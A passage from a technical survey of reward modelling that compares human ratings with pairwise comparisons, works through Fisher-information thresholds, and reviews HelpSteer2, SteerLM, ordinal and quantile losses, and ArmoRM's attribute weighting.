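Ghafouri and colleagues tested only ratings, but comparisons can also be unstable, particularly when people have little or no preference between the options. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons of AI responses after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 cases. When they had originally called one response only slightly better, they preferred it again in 17 of 29 cases (59%), close to the 50% expected by chance.

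### When ratings and comparisons conflict

Ratings and comparisons could disagree even if each were perfectly repeatable. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings from 1 to 7 and direct comparisons for 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. When they converted the ratings into choices, the choices disagreed with the direct comparisons about 60% of the time. The paper's introduction gives 58% for people and 59.4% for GPT-3.5, but its tables swap the two figures.

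Most of the human disagreements involve a tie.

| Result for each pair of answers | Share of the 500 pairs |
|---|---|
| Both methods give a tie | 13.3% |
| Both favour the same answer | 27.3% |
| Ratings tie, comparison favours one answer | 27.5% |
| Ratings favour one answer, comparison ties | 17.5% |
| The methods favour opposite answers | 14.2% |

One-sided ties make up 45.0% of all pairs and about three-quarters of the disagreements. Ties in the ratings are unsurprising because about 80% of the scores were above 4. True reversals make up 14.2% of all pairs, but a third of the pairs in which both methods favoured an answer. The two methods agreed on 40.6% of pairs, which is poor given that we would expect 33% agreement by chance from how often each method produced each result.

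However, different people did the two tasks, 13 for each, so ordinary disagreement between people could produce much of the conflict. Bansal and colleagues measured how often people agree on comparisons by checking one person's choice against the majority of three others, with half credit when only one side declared a tie. Agreement was 62.7%. Applying the same rule to the table gives 63.1% agreement between ratings and comparisons. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the table pools judgements from three people, which should be less noisy than one person's. Even so, ratings and comparisons conflict about as much as different people's comparisons do.

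A further test supports this reading. When annotators rated both answers in a pair side by side, these ratings disagreed with the separate ratings 58% of the time, about as often as ratings disagreed with comparisons.

Bansal and colleagues instead suggest that people attend to different qualities when rating than when comparing. In one example, neither answer followed a long list of instructions for writing a question. Raters gave the first answer a 4 and the second a 2, mainly for breaking the rules. Most people comparing the two preferred the second, one of them because the first was "kind of boring". This probably happens sometimes, but a few examples can't show how often.

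Whether people rated or compared answers also affected which reward model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers from Alpaca. When people compared the selected answers with those of an older OpenAI model, Alpaca alone won 33.9% of the time. Selection by the ratings-trained model raised this to 39.2%, and selection by the comparison-trained model raised it to 45.1%. When people rated the answers instead, the ratings-trained model produced the larger gain, 5 points compared with 4.3.

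A 0.7-point lead on 553 prompts is well within sampling error, so among human judges only the first half of the pattern is convincing. The reversal was clearer with GPT-3.5 as the judge and a different type of reward model. The ratings-trained model led 47.7% to 42.0% when GPT-3.5 rated answers and trailed 43.9% to 47.3% when it compared them. The pattern remained when the researchers converted the ratings into comparisons and trained both models with the same loss, so the difference in loss doesn't explain it.

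A reward model learns any quirks of the method that produced its training labels, and an evaluation that uses the same method will reward those quirks. A fair test of ratings against comparisons therefore needs a standard independent of both, such as the reference translations that Kreutzer and colleagues used.

### Why the studies differ

How much more consistently people compare than rate depends heavily on how close the items are in quality. Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, had eight people both rate and compare image captions. On average, two people made the same choice 95% of the time, while their ratings had a correlation of only 0.65. But each task had only ten questions, and most of the pairs were about 2 points or more apart on a five-point scale, so the choices were easy. Song and colleagues deliberately paired translation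 systems of similar quality and found almost no advantage for comparisons.

Comparisons also seem to help more when the criterion is vague. Among the painting experts, the gain in agreement was largest for overall quality and artistic conception, and smallest for colour. Professional translators who mark errors have a more definite standard for judging a single output, so comparing outputs has less room to improve their consistency.

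Training and instructions can provide such a standard. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, gave professional translators clearer guidelines, a tutorial and a scale from 0 to 100 in steps of 5, with descriptions of each range. The average difference between two translators' scores fell from 15.9 points to 13.4. The researchers introduced these changes together, so we can't tell which helped.

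A rating scale with few points makes exact matches more likely but creates ties, which count against ratings when researchers convert them into choices. Adding points reduces ties but records small changes that may be noise. None of these studies varied only the number of points, so its effect on their results is uncertain.

Comparing outputs usually involves both seeing several at once and choosing between them. Zouhar and colleagues separated the two by showing translators one to four translations at once while still asking them to score each one.

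| Translations on screen | Average difference between two translators | Average difference when one translator repeats a score | Seconds per passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 77.8 |
| 2 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 55.4 |
| 3 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 53.7 |
| 4 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 59.3 |

Translators agreed with each other more and worked 31% faster with three translations on the screen than with one, but each translator's own scores did not become more consistent. Showing several translations together therefore provides some of the benefit of comparison while keeping absolute scores.

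## How much information a rating carries compared with a comparison

A score out of 100 can take 100 values and a comparison only two, so a noisy score might still reveal more about quality than a reliable comparison. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) makes this argument for ratings. Learning from comparisons may also take more human time, because each one conveys a single bit.

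A comparison between two answers carries at most one bit, and a rating on a 100-point scale carries at most 6.6 bits. The actual amount depends on noise. If answer quality and rating noise are both normally distributed with the same variance, a rating carries at most half a bit about an answer's quality, however fine the scale.

### Sorting scores into choices

A stronger argument for ratings is that two scores can always be sorted to produce a choice, but a choice can't be turned back into scores. By the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing data can't add information about whatever produced it. Choices made by sorting scores therefore can't be more informative about quality than the scores themselves, so a developer seems to lose nothing by collecting scores.

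The theorem is sound, but it covers only choices derived from the scores. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) point out in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* that people don't compare two things by first scoring each one. For example, someone can see that one circle is bigger than another without estimating the area of either. If direct choices are less noisy than choices derived from scores, they can be more informative without violating the inequality.

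### Seven crowdsourcing tasks

Shah and colleagues tested this with seven tasks on the paid crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk. They recruited 100 people for each task and randomly assigned them either to give a number for each item or to compare the items in pairs. They turned the numbers into choices by comparing each person's answers to consecutive questions, and counted a tie as half an error.

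In 2014, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues reported an error rate of 6% for direct comparisons of circle areas and 18% for sorted estimates. For distances between American cities, the error rates were 17% and 46%. The gap for city distances nearly disappeared in the revised results they published in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015).

| Task | Error, direct comparisons | Error, sorted scores | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
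|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle areas | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| City distances | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Piano tones | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Quality of product taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |

The last two tasks have no correct answers, so their "error" is how often people disagreed with each other. Comparisons did better on six of the seven tasks. But a rough calculation from the reported standard deviations suggests that, among the tasks with correct answers, only the gaps for circles and tones are clearly larger than sampling error.

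*Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) pooled the six tasks other than circles and tested whether direct choices and sorted scores follow the same distribution. The test, which assumes no particular model of how people choose, rejected the hypothesis that they do (p = 0.003). This is good evidence that the premise of the sorting argument is false, though the test doesn't measure which kind of choice is more accurate.

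The times in the table are for the whole task. Judging by the number of responses in those six tasks, people who compared items saw each one once, as half of a pair, so they made half as many judgements as people who rated them. One comparison therefore took about 0.9 to 1.5 times as long as one rating.

For three of the tasks, Shah and colleagues also combined the answers of five randomly chosen people into a single set of estimates. Comparisons ordered the items better than ratings did in all three. The squared error from comparisons was lower for distances (0.168 against 0.330 for ratings) and tones (0.444 against 0.508), and slightly higher for spelling (0.358 against 0.350).

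The result for distances is doubtful. The combined scores had a rank correlation of 0.085, so they put only about 54% of pairs in the right order, while individual people's scores put 80% in the right order in the revised table. The figures for the combined scores are identical in the 2014 and 2015 papers, so they may still reflect the uncorrected data.

### A theorem with loose constants

The 2014 paper also asks which method gives better estimates when people make $n$ judgements of $d$ items, spread evenly. It assumes that a score is the item's quality plus normal noise with variance $\sigma_c^2$. For comparisons it uses the Thurstone model, in which a person perceives the gap between two items with normal noise of variance $\sigma_o^2$ and picks the item that seems better:

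$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \Phi(\Delta/\sigma_o).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the true gap in quality and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is a probit model, which resembles Bradley–Terry but uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one.

The theorem concerns the minimax risk, which is the average squared error of the best possible estimator on the least favourable set of qualities. Per item, and for large enough $n$, it is

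$$R_{\text{scores}} = \frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n}, \qquad 0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n} \;\le\; R_{\text{comparisons}} \;\le\; \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n}.$$

The first formula is the variance of an average, since each item gets $n/d$ scores. In the second, $\kappa = \Phi(2B/\sigma_o)\,(1-\Phi(2B/\sigma_o))$, where qualities average zero and $B$ is the largest absolute value one can have. So $\kappa$ is the variance of a choice between the best and worst possible items. It is at most 1/4 and approaches zero as that choice becomes certain.

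Both risks are proportional to $d/n$, so which method is better depends on the noise and the range of qualities, not on the number of items or judgements. However, the theorem's constants are too loose to show which is better in any realistic case. If $B$ and $\sigma_o$ are both 1, the theorem guarantees an advantage for comparisons only when the noise in a score has a standard deviation above about 100, and for scores only when it is below about 0.004.

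Lee and Courtade later proved stronger lower bounds in *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons*. Shah and colleagues advise measuring both kinds of noise on a few items with known answers before choosing a method.

### One comparison against two ratings

A calculation for a single pair gives a sharper threshold. It uses Fisher information, which measures how precisely data determine an unknown quantity. With many independent judgements, the variance of the best estimate is about 1 divided by the total information.

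The difference between two ratings has variance $2\sigma_c^2$, so the ratings carry $1/(2\sigma_c^2)$ of information about the gap. For a probit comparison the information is

$$I(\Delta) = \frac{\varphi(\Delta/\sigma_o)^2}{\sigma_o^2\,\Phi(\Delta/\sigma_o)\,\big(1-\Phi(\Delta/\sigma_o)\big)},$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density. At a gap of zero this equals $(2/\pi)/\sigma_o^2$, or about $0.64/\sigma_o^2$. One comparison therefore beats two ratings when

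$$\sigma_o^2 < \frac{4}{\pi}\,\sigma_c^2 \approx 1.27\,\sigma_c^2.$$

Suppose both variances are 1 and a developer wants to estimate a gap near zero with a standard error of 0.2, which requires 25 units of information. The developer would need 40 comparisons or 100 ratings, 50 of each answer. If people did compare by scoring both answers first, $\sigma_o^2$ would be 2, and the developer would need 79 comparisons. Each comparison would then carry only 64% of the information in the two ratings. The data-processing inequality leads us to expect such a loss.

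In the journal version of their paper, Shah et al. infer from the lower error rates that $\sigma_o^2$ is below $2\sigma_c^2$. A direct comparison then identifies the better item more often than sorting two ratings does, but it carries more information about the size of the gap only if $\sigma_o^2$ is below $1.27\sigma_c^2$.

We can estimate the noise ratio roughly by treating all pairs in a task as having the same gap. The revised error rates then imply that $\sigma_o^2$ is about $0.75\sigma_c^2$ for circles and $0.87\sigma_c^2$ for tones, which favours comparisons. It is about $1.4\sigma_c^2$ for ages and $1.6\sigma_c^2$ for distances, which favours ratings. Spelling falls almost exactly on the threshold.

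However, two ratings took 1.4 to 2.3 times as long as one comparison in the six tasks where the times can be compared. This raises the threshold when equal time is spent on each to between 1.7 and 2.9 times $\sigma_c^2$. On these rough figures, comparisons give more information per minute about close items in all five tasks with correct answers.

### When the gap is large

The advantage of comparisons disappears as the gap grows. The table sets both variances to 1.

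| True gap | Chance that the better answer wins | Information from one comparison | Information from two ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 84% | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 97.7% | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.015 | 0.50 |

At a gap of 3, it takes 34 comparisons to match the information in two ratings, because the better answer almost always wins. It would also almost always win at a gap of 4, so the result barely distinguishes the two cases. *Reviving The Classics* (2025), which uses Fisher information to select pairs for labelling, therefore recommends pairs whose outcome is not close to certain.

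Losing the size of the gap between two answers is harmless if the developer needs only their order. At a gap of 2, one comparison identifies the better answer 98% of the time, and sorting two ratings does so 92% of the time.

The calculation also treats $\sigma_o$ as known, but *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that choices alone reveal only the ratio of the gap to the noise. An even split may mean that two answers are equally good, or that raters didn't look closely enough to notice a large difference. Repeated ratings don't have this problem, because their spread shows how noisy they are. In Xing's model, when the gap is small, the information in a choice is proportional to the square of the rater's attention, so a rater who is half as attentive provides a quarter of the information.

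Xing also analysed 31,854 choices by 25 people who judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The most sensitive person responded six times as strongly to a given difference as the least sensitive. On average, one choice conveyed 0.33 bits about which bar was closer and 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. The response time conveyed 0.035 bits about how much closer it was. This was a perceptual task, so the figures may not apply to judgements of AI answers.

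### When different people rate the two answers

So far, the two ratings have differed only by random noise, as they do when one person gives both. If two people give them, the variance of their offsets, $\tau^2$, is added to the noise of each rating. The information in the two ratings falls to $1/(2(\sigma_c^2+\tau^2))$, and one comparison beats them when

$$\sigma_o^2 < \frac{4}{\pi}\,(\sigma_c^2+\tau^2).$$

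With Raj's estimates of these variances for PRISM, the threshold would rise from 1.27 to 1.54 times $\sigma_c^2$. The comparison is unaffected because the same person sees both answers. Shah and colleagues sorted only scores from the same person, so their error rates don't reflect this disadvantage of pooled ratings.

### Several answers to one prompt

Sorting $k$ ratings gives $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, but this number overstates how much information the ratings carry, because the pairs are not independent. If a rater scores answer A one point too high, A's lead over every other answer is one point too large. The gap between A and C is also the sum of the gap between A and B and the gap between B and C, so $k$ ratings contain only $k-1$ separate gaps. A developer who treats the 6 pairs from four ratings as independent measurements will calculate half the true variance for the estimated gaps. With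 nine ratings, the calculated variance will be less than a quarter of the true value.

Rankings have a similar problem, as Rastogi and colleagues note that pairs taken from one ranking are not necessarily independent. In their analysis of a standard ranking model, they avoid this by using only pairs that have no item in common, so a ranking of four answers gives two pairs instead of six.

Comparing all the pairs directly does provide $k(k-1)/2$ independent observations, as long as people judge each pair afresh. It also takes more judgements, so a fair test gives both methods the same number. For answers of similar quality, a Fisher information calculation then favours comparisons when

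$$\sigma_o^2 < \frac{4}{\pi}\cdot\frac{k}{k-1}\,\sigma_c^2.$$

The threshold is $1.70\sigma_c^2$ for four answers and approaches $1.27\sigma_c^2$ as the number grows.

This assumes the comparisons cover all pairs evenly. If people compare each item only with the next one in a chain, errors build up along it. Shah and colleagues prove that the total squared error then grows at least as fast as $d^3/n$, compared with $d^2/n$ when coverage is even.

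### Few points and low ceilings

Real rating scales also have a limited number of points and a maximum. Suppose a rater perceives quality with normally distributed noise, with a standard deviation of one point, and rounds to the nearest whole number from 1 to 5. If the rater perceives an answer as a 3 on average, the rounded rating keeps 91% of the information in the unrounded one, so having only five points loses little information.

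The ceiling removes much more information. The share falls to 64% for an answer perceived on average as a 5, and to 27% for one perceived as a 6. The lenient rater from the earlier example, who adds 2 points, would perceive an answer of quality 4 as a 6. For two close answers at that level, one comparison carries more information than two ratings whenever $\sigma_o^2$ is below about $4.6\sigma_c^2$, because comparisons have no ceiling.

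An approval is a rating on a scale with two levels. For an answer exactly at the rater's threshold for approval, it keeps 64% of the information in an unrounded rating. For an answer 2 points above the threshold, it keeps 13%.

Bunched scores have the same effect on a whole dataset. A five-point rating can carry at most 2.3 bits, and only if raters use all five scores equally often. If 45% of answers get a 5, another 45% get a 4, and 6%, 3% and 1% get the lower scores, the limit drops to 1.5 bits. Two answers drawn at random would then tie 41% of the time, compared with 20% with equal use.

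Such bunching is common. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) uses several benchmarks with 1 to 5 ratings from people or GPT-4, and the average rating is above 3 in every one. Bunching also helps explain the many ties that Bansal and colleagues found on their seven-point scale, where people gave a large share of answers a perfect 7.

*What Is Missing* (Stranges and Yang, 2026) replaces the numerical rating with a written description of what an answer lacks, then computes a continuous rating from the similarity between the description and the answer. This produced fewer ties and larger gaps than discrete ratings did. But adding random decimals to a 1 to 5 rating would also eliminate ties, so the new gaps are informative only if they reflect differences in quality.

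## Reward models trained to predict scores on several attributes

A single rating doesn't record why a rater liked an answer. In some datasets, raters therefore score each answer on several attributes, such as correctness and verbosity. Developers train a regression reward model to predict each score, then combine the predictions into a single reward for training.

### From ratings to a reward

Like other reward models, this one is a language model with a new last layer. The layer takes the list of numbers $h(x,y)$ that the model has computed by the last token, and it outputs a score for each attribute $k$ instead of a single reward:

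$$\hat s_k(x,y) = w_k^{\top}h(x,y) + c_k.$$

Training minimises the squared error between these scores and people's ratings $s_k$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \big(\hat s_k(x,y)-s_k\big)^2\Big].$$

With enough data, each output $\hat s_k$ approaches the average rating that similar answers receive. The reward is a weighted sum of these outputs, $R=\sum_k v_k\hat s_k$, and the developer chooses the weights $v_k$.

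In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to score answers on five attributes, each on a scale from 0 to 4. To combine the scores, they used weights of 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness, 0.45 for coherence, and 0 for complexity and verbosity.

| Attribute | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 3 | 3.4 |
| Correctness | 0.8 | 3 | 3 |
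| Coherence | 0.45 | 4 | 4 |
| Verbosity | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Reward | | 6.15 | 6.41 |

The long answer's reward is higher by 0.26. Suppose the developer thinks the policy writes too much and gives verbosity a weight of −0.2. The short answer's reward falls to 5.95 and the long answer's to 5.81, so the short answer now ranks higher, as it would with any verbosity weight below −0.13. The predicted ratings are the same whichever weight is used, so the developer can't use them to decide which weight is right.

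### HelpSteer and HelpSteer2

Nvidia released the HelpSteer dataset in 2023 and HelpSteer2 in 2024. Annotators for both rated answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In HelpSteer, one model wrote up to four answers to each prompt, and one annotator rated each answer. HelpSteer2 has 10,681 prompts, most of them from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. Each prompt has two answers from different sources, including several generations of Nvidia models and some human writers.

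At least three annotators rated each answer in HelpSteer2, and two more rated it if the first three differed by more than 2 points on helpfulness. Each annotator rated both answers to a prompt in sequence, so that a much better answer would get a much higher score. The researchers and their contractor, Scale AI, kept the three ratings that agreed most and dropped annotators who often disagreed with others. They also removed about 10% of the samples because the remaining helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points. In all, they discarded about half of the ratings.

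Raters' agreement on helpfulness, measured by a weighted kappa, rose from 0.47 in the first batches to 0.79 in the final data. Clearer guidelines probably helped, but some of the increase comes from keeping the ratings that agree most, which raises agreement even if nobody rates more accurately.

Rating the answers in sequence may also have reduced the differences in scores between prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimate that these differences account for 24% of the variation in HelpSteer's helpfulness ratings but only 2% in HelpSteer2's. The two datasets also differ in their prompts, answers and annotators, so the cause is uncertain.

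RewardBench tests reward models on 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. A model passes an item if it scores the better answer higher. A 340-billion-parameter Nvidia model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 92.0%, the highest on the leaderboard in June 2024. Llama 3 70B scored 88.8% when trained on HelpSteer2, compared with 79.1% when trained on Open Assistant and 73.9% when trained on HH-RLHF, two older preference datasets.

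Wang, Dong and colleagues attribute part of this success to regression, since a rating gives more information than a binary choice. But the same Llama model scored only 66.1% after training on the original HelpSteer, which has the same five attributes. The better answers and ratings in HelpSteer2 therefore seem to have mattered more than the use of attributes.

### Asking for attributes directly

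Nvidia also used these reward models for SteerLM, a method that avoids the weighted sum. The reward model labels a set of example answers with attribute scores, and the developer fine-tunes a language model to produce each answer given the prompt and those scores. Users can then request particular scores, including a middle value for verbosity, whereas a weighted sum treats more verbosity as either always better or always worse. For example, Wang, Dong and colleagues got better answers by requesting 2 for verbosity and complexity than by requesting 4.

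The original method didn't check that answers had the requested scores. SteerLM 2.0 trains the model towards a distribution given by Bayes' rule,

$$P(y\mid a,x)\;\propto\;P(a\mid x,y)\,P(y\mid x),$$

where $a$ is the set of requested scores. The second factor is how likely an ordinary model is to write the answer, and the first is how likely that answer is to receive the requested scores. A regression model predicts a single number, so the researchers had to assume a spread around it. They used the same formula for every attribute, although people agree much less about some attributes than others.

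SteerLM 2.0 scored 8.28 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of multi-part requests that GPT-4 grades, compared with 8.17 for the original SteerLM and 8.13 for reinforcement learning on the weighted sum. On Arena Hard, a benchmark with many coding questions, it scored 39.1, about the same as the original SteerLM's 39.3 and below the 42.5 that a model trained with DPO scored.

### What a model can learn from an unreliable attribute

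Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated the reliability of a single rater in HelpSteer2 by comparing one annotator's ratings with the others'. The last column below estimates the reliability of the average of three such raters with a standard formula, $3\rho/(1+2\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the reliability of a single rater.

| Attribute | One rater ($\rho$) | Average of three raters |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.62 | 0.83 |
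| Correctness | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Coherence | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Complexity | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Verbosity | 0.44 | 0.70 |

A reliability of 0.26 means only 26% of the variance in one person's coherence ratings comes from differences between answers that other raters would also see. Even a perfect predictor of the average rating would correlate at only 0.51 with one person's ratings. Coherence ratings would need about 14 raters per answer to be as reliable as helpfulness ratings are with three.

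The coherence ratings have low reliability because nearly all the answers were coherent, which leaves few differences to detect. The average coherence score was 3.64 out of 4, with a standard deviation about half that of helpfulness. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that the random error in a coherence rating is no larger than in a helpfulness rating, so the raters were not necessarily careless about coherence.

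Independent errors average out over many answers, so a model can still learn an attribute with unreliable ratings, but it needs more data. With too little data, it minimises squared error by always predicting a score near the average. This may be why some of the coherence models in Raj's experiments gave nearly the same prediction for every answer.

A nearly constant output has little influence on the reward, whatever its weight. Correctness has a weight of 0.8 and coherence a weight of 0.45. If the predictions varied as much as the released ratings do, a one-standard-deviation difference would change the reward by 1.02 points for correctness and 0.29 for coherence, a much larger contrast than between the weights.

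Systematic rating errors are worse than random ones because more data doesn't remove them. If raters tend to mark down the coherence of answers they think are wrong, the model learns to do the same, and its coherence score partly measures correctness.

### Losses that don't assume an exact score

Squared error treats a rating as an exact measurement on an evenly spaced scale with no ceiling. An ordinal loss drops these assumptions by using the cumulative link model described earlier, with the reward model's output in place of quality and no rater terms. Training also fits the thresholds between categories, and the loss is the negative log of the probability of the observed category.

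An ordinal loss corrects for uneven steps between ratings and for the cap at the top rating. Suppose an answer gets a 5, the top rating, and the highest threshold is at 4.5. If the model's output rises from 5 to 6, squared error increases from 0 to 1, so training pushes the output back down. The ordinal loss falls from 0.47 to 0.20, so the model can score an excellent answer above one that barely earned its 5.

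There is little evidence about how much an ordinal loss helps in practice. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested one ordinal model, WildReward-8B, which learned from signs of user satisfaction. The answers it selected from HelpSteer had an average helpfulness of 3.24, compared with 3.20 to 3.33 for six other models. Its training data differed from theirs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

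A reward model trained with a classification loss predicts a probability for each possible rating. This avoids assuming that the steps between ratings are equal. It also lets the model represent disagreement. If half of raters score an answer 1 and half score it 5, the model can put 50% on each, whereas a model trained with squared error would predict 3. But the classification loss ignores the order of the ratings. If the true rating is 5 and the model gives it a probability of 60%, the loss is the same whether the other 40% is on 4 or on 1.

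Quantile regression represents disagreement while keeping the order. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, trained a separate output for each of several evenly spaced quantiles of every attribute. For the quantile at level $u$, the loss for predicting $\hat q$ when the rating is $s$ is

$$\ell_u = \begin{cases} u\,(s-\hat q) & \text{if } s\ge\hat q,\\ (1-u)\,(\hat q-s) & \text{if } s<\hat q.\end{cases}$$

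At level 0.1, the loss for predicting a point too high is nine times the loss for predicting a point too low. The best prediction is therefore the score that only 10% of ratings fall below. For an answer that everyone rates 3, this is 3, and for the answer that divides raters between 1 and 5, it is 1.

A developer can use the predicted distribution of rewards to avoid answers that some people hate. Dorka trained a policy to maximise the average of $-e^{-\lambda r}$ over this distribution, which penalises low rewards heavily. With $\lambda=1$, the answer that everyone rates 3 gets −0.05, while the divisive answer with the same mean gets −0.19. The resulting policy gave fewer extremely bad responses than one trained on the mean.

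The method is less good at representing conflict between attributes. Dorka combines the attributes by averaging their quantiles, with weights that depend on the prompt. If an answer's helpfulness is certainly 5 and its safety is certainly 1, equal weights give a combined reward of exactly 3, which doesn't show that the two scores conflict.

A simpler option is for the model to output a mean $\mu$ and a variance $v$ for each attribute. Assuming normally distributed ratings, the loss is

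$$\frac{(s-\mu)^2}{2v}+\frac12\log v.$$

The model can then reduce the influence of noisy ratings by predicting a high variance for them. Like a set of quantiles, this variance describes disagreement and noise in the ratings. It does not reliably identify answers unlike anything in the training data, because the model can predict a low variance for those too.

### Learned weights in ArmoRM

These losses change how a model learns each attribute, but a fixed weighted sum of the scores still gives safety the same weight for a maths problem as for a question about poisons. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces ArmoRM, a reward model that chooses the weights for each prompt.

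ArmoRM predicts scores on 19 attributes from eight datasets, including HelpSteer and the GPT-4 ratings in UltraFeedback. The researchers rescaled every rating to run from 0 to 1. They treated HelpSteer's helpfulness and UltraFeedback's helpfulness as separate attributes because different judges had applied different rubrics. No answer had ratings for all 19 attributes, so they computed the squared error for each answer using only the ratings it had.

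A small network called a gate then takes the prompt and outputs 19 positive weights that sum to one. Suppose one answer to a prompt scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, and a refusal scores 0.3 and 0.95. With a weight of 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.1 on safety, the answer gets 0.83 overall and the refusal about 0.37. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the answer gets 0.41 and the refusal about 0.76.

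The researchers trained ArmoRM's gate with the Bradley–Terry loss on roughly a million comparisons, keeping the rest of the model fixed. They had taken the underlying language model from a reward model also trained on comparisons. Because ArmoRM uses both ratings and comparisons, its results are not evidence that ratings alone work better.

Most of the attributes turned out to be highly correlated with verbosity, so any positive weights would have favoured long answers. Wang, Xiong and colleagues corrected each attribute by subtracting a multiple of the verbosity score:

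$$r_i' = r_i-\lambda_i\,r_{\text{verbose}},$$

with $\lambda_i$ set so that the corrected attribute had no correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback. This removes the bias on average, but it could still be present for some kinds of prompt and overcorrected for others.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the comparison-trained model it was built on and 89.3 for Nvidia's much larger 340-billion-parameter model. On the benchmark's four main categories, Dorka's quantile version of the same design scored 91.2, compared with 90.8 for ArmoRM. The benchmark uses only the mean of the predicted distribution, so it can't measure the main benefit of predicting quantiles.

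Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimate that differences between prompts account for 81% of the variation in ArmoRM's combined reward on HelpSteer2, compared with 51% for its helpfulness output alone. This is probably because the gate puts more weight on generally high-scoring attributes for some prompts, which raises the reward of every answer to those prompts. The Bradley–Terry loss can't correct this, because adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the loss.

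### Whether attributes explain the reward

Supporters of attribute models say that they make rewards interpretable. The reward is a weighted sum of the model's outputs, so a developer who saw that 60% of a high reward came from verbosity could change the weights. But this breakdown is a useful explanation only if each output measures the attribute it is named after, and there are several reasons to doubt that it does.

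Ratings on different attributes may also be correlated because of halo, where a rater's overall impression of a response affects every score. In HelpSteer2, the correlation between helpfulness and correctness is 0.94. Some of this must be real, because a wrong answer is rarely helpful. But if raters' errors on the two attributes were independent, the correlation could be at most about 0.83, given the reliabilities in the table above, or about 0.92, given the higher agreement among the three ratings that the researchers kept. The errors must therefore be correlated. Halo would cause this, but so would raters missing a factual mistake and scoring both attributes too high as a result.

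When two outputs are this closely correlated, shifting weight from one to the other barely changes the reward, so their separate weights mean little. Wang, Dong and colleagues chose the weights of 0.65 and 0.8 because those values best separated the better answers from the worse ones on RewardBench, not as estimates of what people value.

The named attributes also leave much of the reward unexplained. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested how well the five human ratings in HelpSteer2 explain the scores of six reward models, three of which predict attributes. The ratings explained only 31–42% of the variation in scores among answers to the same prompt. Errors in the ratings account for some of the rest, but the models probably also respond to features outside the five attributes.

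In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) found the directions in each model's internal numbers that correspond to helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The cosines ranged from 0.34 to 0.95 in ArmoRM and from 0.53 to 0.92 in Skywork-Reward, a model with a single output. ArmoRM may therefore separate some qualities better than Skywork-Reward does, but others nearly coincide.

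Nadaf also ranked internal components by how much they appeared to contribute to the reward, and again by how much the reward changed when their activity was swapped. In ArmoRM the two rankings were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.03. The test used only one pair of answers for each of three qualities, so this figure is imprecise. It is still a reason not to treat a breakdown of the reward as an account of what caused it.

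A more direct test would change only one property of an answer, such as its length. If changing the length moved the correctness score as much as the verbosity score, the name "correctness" would be misleading.

### Regression against comparisons

The cleanest comparison between the two kinds of training uses one attribute, helpfulness. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on the same 6,667 pairs from HelpSteer2, using either regression on the ratings or the Bradley–Terry loss. Both methods ordered about 75% of held-out HelpSteer2 pairs correctly. On HelpSteer, regression was right 68.1% of the time and Bradley–Terry 66.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. But regression was clearly better at selecting answers across prompts.

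They also tested six released models of about 8 billion parameters, using the helpfulness output of those that predict attributes.

| Model | Trained on | HelpSteer2 pairs ordered correctly | Average helpfulness of the top 30% in HelpSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Comparisons | 77% | 3.27 |
| Skywork-Reward v0.2 | Comparisons | 75% | 3.24 |
| Tulu 3 | Comparisons | 73% | 3.20 |
| URM | Ratings | 74% | 3.28 |
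| ArmoRM | Ratings | 73% | 3.33 |
| DPA | Ratings | 70% | 3.30 |

The pattern is similar. Comparison-trained models did slightly better within prompts, and attribute models slightly better across prompts. However, ArmoRM and DPA were trained on HelpSteer ratings, which may explain why they did best in the last column.

### Yes-or-no principles

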